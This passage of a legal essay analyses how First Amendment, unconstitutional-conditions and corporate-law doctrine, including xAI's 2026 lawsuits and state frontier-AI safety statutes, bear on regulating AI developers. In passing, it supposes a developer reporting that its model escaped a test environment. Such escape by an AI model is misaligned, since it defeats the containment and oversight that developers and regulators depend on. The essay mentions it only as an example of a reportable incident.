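Scalia's view prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010. A conservative non-profit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 presidential primaries, but federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts in the thirty days before a primary. Five of the nine justices struck down the ban and overruled *Austin*. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion repeated Scalia's sentence about special advantages. Kennedy added that individuals also pay for their speech with money from the economic marketplace, and that *Austin*'s reasoning would let Congress silence newspapers, since most of them belong to corporations.

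Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main dissent, which three other justices joined. He argued that legislatures may regulate companies' election spending more closely than individuals', because companies differ from people in ways that matter in an election. They cannot vote or hold office, foreigners may control them, and their managers spend other people's money. Limited liability and perpetual life also help them gather far more money than most people could. Their owners and managers remain free to speak for themselves. Stevens did not argue that companies lose their right to speak by accepting limited liability. He accused the majority of rejecting "a century of history", during which the Court had accepted that corporations' special characteristics called for careful regulation.

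Stevens's argument would only modestly help someone who wants to restrict AI developers' speech. Limited liability is one item on his list, and the list as a whole is about elections. Even under his approach, a state would have to show how the corporate form contributes to the danger it wants to prevent.

In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld requirements that the sponsors of political broadcasts identify themselves and report their spending. Even when a government cannot stop a company from speaking, it may still be able to require the company to disclose facts, as most AI safety laws do.

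### When a benefit may have conditions

Scalia was applying the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which a government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. One of the cases he cited, *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), concerned a property-tax exemption that California offered to veterans who signed a declaration that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. California did not have to offer the exemption, but the Supreme Court reasoned that denying someone an exemption because of what they say amounts to fining them for saying it, and it refused to let California enforce the requirement.

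Without such a doctrine, few people would keep their rights for long, because almost everyone depends on the government for something. A state could, for example, require people to give up criticising the governor in return for a driving licence.

Governments may still attach many conditions. They can decide what their own grants pay for, so a clinic that receives public money for vaccinations has no right to spend it on political advertisements. But Scalia pointed to a 1984 case in which the Court protected public broadcasters from a ban on editorials. Under the ban, a station that got only 1% of its income from federal grants could not editorialise even with its private money. No identifiable part of a company's money comes from limited liability, so it is much less like a grant than that station's federal funding was.

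A government can also require something in return for a benefit if it could have required the same thing directly. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in 2006, when it let Congress withhold federal money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. This exception matters most for AI because, if no constitutional right protects a developer against compulsory testing, a state can require the tests without offering anything in exchange.

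The Court has a more exact rule for land. When a shop owner in Tigard, Oregon, wanted to expand, the city demanded part of her land for flood drainage and a bicycle path. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court held that such a demand must be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Courts have not extended this test to company charters, but it captures what is reasonable in the privilege argument. A requirement to carry insurance is related to the harm that limited liability may leave uncompensated, while a ban on political advertisements is not.

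The state could also withdraw limited liability from all AI developers. Scalia himself said that the state need not grant it, and a general change in who pays a company's debts does not restrict anyone's speech. But the state could not withdraw it only from developers that campaign against regulation.

### Owners who want the company to carry their beliefs

Critics of limited liability used a different version of the argument in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The Green family owns Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops. Federal rules required employers' health plans to cover contraceptives, some of which the Greens objected to on religious grounds. The family and the company relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a statute that protects religious exercise more strongly than the Constitution does.

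In a lower court, Judge Scott Matheson had asked whether the owners could "have their corporate veil and pierce it too". Forty-four corporate and criminal law professors told the Supreme Court that they could not. In a brief that *Critique of Corporate Law Professors' Brief* (Bainbridge, 2014) quotes in part, they argued that a company's rights and obligations are separate from its shareholders'. Shareholders chose this separation and rely on it to avoid paying the company's debts, so the professors argued that they should not be able to ignore it when they want the company to act on their personal beliefs.

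Bainbridge had already proposed a way around this difficulty, called reverse veil piercing. In veil piercing, a court ignores the separation between a company and its owners, ordinarily to help creditors. The reverse kind does so for the owners' benefit. Minnesota's highest court did this in 1985 for a farming couple whose company owned their land, letting them protect their home from a creditor as if they had owned it themselves. The legal blog Balkinization (2014) objected that Bainbridge's proposal would let the Greens "reap the sweet and also avoid the bitter".

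The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the companies were entitled to an exemption (Sepinwall 2015, *Corporate Piety and Impropriety*). It found that the statute protected the companies themselves, so it did not need reverse veil piercing. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that the law gives rights to companies to protect the people behind them. The Greens could have brought a religious claim if they had run their shops without incorporating, so the government's position would have made them choose between that claim and the advantages of incorporation that their competitors had. This is close to Scalia's point about what the state may demand in return for a benefit.

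Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that people who incorporate escape responsibility for the company's obligations, and asked why the separation should hold only when it suits them. Her question is a good one, but the law already separates owners from companies for some purposes and not others, as it does when taxing limited liability companies. Limited liability therefore does not settle whether the law should also treat owners' beliefs as separate from the company's.

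Some professors later proposed that shareholders who wanted an exemption should certify that they and their company had the same identity and interests. The National Law Review published a reply that no sensible shareholder would sign, because signing would be a big step towards personal liability, and that "shareholder liability, moreover, has never been the price for corporate beliefs". Companies already pursue causes such as sustainability without a certificate, but they don't usually ask to be excused from a law that binds everyone else.

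The professors' argument would do little to weaken an AI developer's claim even if the Court had accepted it. It concerns owners who want to exercise their own rights through a company, whereas a developer that objects to a disclosure law usually claims that the company itself has a right not to speak. *Hobby Lobby* does not help developers much either, because the statute it applied protects only religious exercise and binds only the federal government. A company could not use it to challenge a state audit as too expensive.

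### Speech and business get different protection

American courts once protected freedom of enterprise strongly. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakery workers to sixty hours a week because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court gave up this approach in the 1930s. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), it upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices thought the law might often be wasteful, but it was enough that the legislature could have had some reason for it.

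The test a law must pass now depends mostly on what it restricts:

| Kind of rule | What the state must usually show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary economic or safety rule | A conceivable link to a legitimate aim |
| Duty to give customers plain, uncontroversial facts | A reasonable link to the state's aim, without an undue burden |
| Other rules about commercial speech | A substantial aim, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
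| Rule aimed at what other speech says | A compelling aim and a rule closely fitted to it |

A rule that required developers to test their models, guard them against theft or carry insurance would normally fall in the top row. The state could defend it by saying that an AI disaster might kill people, without having to show that limited liability is a privilege. The same rule could bind a partnership whose owners had no limited liability. The moral argument about firms that cannot compensate their victims is therefore legally unnecessary for most safety rules.

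In the bottom row, *Citizens United* rules out the claim that a company must stay silent in return for its owners' limited liability. In the two middle rows, a state might still benefit from using limited liability as evidence about harm. If it wanted early warning of dangerous faults, it could point out how much of a disaster's cost would go unpaid. That makes its interest in prevention more substantial, but it does not imply that the company has given up any right. Like the moral argument, this one applies to anyone else who could not pay.

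### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's xAI has brought the main constitutional challenges to state AI laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's two main claims, which are that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak and the Fifth Amendment's protection of property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets.

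In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal thought the law probably regulated only commercial speech, because it gives customers information that helps them choose between models. He then applied a stricter test than the one xAI had proposed, the third in the table. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under that test, but not that it was likely to win.

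xAI appealed. California's attorney general told the appeals court that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). On 18 November, xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision, and ten days later the judges had still not published a ruling, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. Other developers have been less hostile to the law. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

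The trade-secret claim again raises the question of whether a company has given up rights in exchange for a government benefit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could not demand compensation when the government disclosed safety data that the company had submitted knowing this might happen. Monsanto had exchanged the data for permission to sell a dangerous product, not for its corporate charter. In 2015 the Court refused to apply the same reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special favour from the government. A state that licensed dangerous AI models could compare them to pesticides, but it would have a much weaker case if it claimed that developers had given up their secrets in return for limited liability.

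In April 2026, xAI also sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, complaining that it would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Later that month, a judge suspended enforcement at both parties' request (HR Dive, 2026). Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one focused on transparency and consumers' rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law takes effect in January 2027, but enforcement was still suspended and the lawsuit was continuing when Mills reported on the case (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*,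 2026).

xAI's third target was a Minnesota ban on technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued in July 2026, five days before the ban took effect and almost three months after the governor had signed it. In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violated the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed.

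None of these laws is about catastrophes. But according to Lawfare, a ruling on AB 2013 will probably shape how courts judge other AI transparency laws, so it could affect those that do address catastrophes.

### Which safety duties are about speech

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the largest frontier AI developers. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the main duties under the California and New York laws and describes the Illinois law as similar. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits.

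| Duty | Where | Speech or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | All three states | Speech to the public |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | Speech, but only to officials |
| Follow the published plan | California | Conduct |
| Do not punish whistleblowers | California | Conduct |
| Let independent auditors examine the company | Illinois, from 2028 | Mostly conduct |

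The duties to publish and report are among the easiest to justify morally but the most open to legal challenge, because a state may have to pass a stricter test to compel speech than to order a company to change how it works.

A requirement to publish a safety plan may also be harder to defend than AB 2013. The training data summaries required by AB 2013 help customers compare products, but a plan to stop a model from helping terrorists build a weapon mostly concerns people who will never buy the model, so a court might not regard it as commercial speech. In 2024, the federal appeals court for California and other western states blocked a law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to take positions on political controversies. Technical safety plans are much less political, but they still require judgments about how likely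 a disaster is.

Requirements to report incidents are legally safer. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the same court has let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but has temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change. An AI developer's report that its model escaped a test environment is more like a report of its own emissions than a forecast of risk. Governments also collect facts about accidents from many other industries.

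A ban on releasing a dangerous model could be the hardest case, because it looks like a rule about conduct but a developer could argue that a model is a form of expression. Some federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech. In 2001, one of them still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The same reasoning could support a ban on releasing a model that breaks into hospital computers, but it would not support a ban on one that gives unwelcome political opinions. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge, in a case about children's social media, told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms choosing "interesting" content are not protected speech.

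### Freedom of enterprise in Europe

Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business, a right that American courts stopped enforcing in the 1930s. An AI developer could invoke it against compulsory testing, but governments may restrict the freedom for the public good if the restriction is proportionate.

In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster had bought exclusive rights to show European football matches in Austria. EU law required it to let other channels use short extracts in their news programmes and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access, which here was nothing. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule because the public's interest in information outweighed the broadcaster's interest in charging a fee. A European court that weighed a safety rule in the same way could consider that a developer's victims might go uncompensated,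 without deciding that the owners had given up any right by forming a company.
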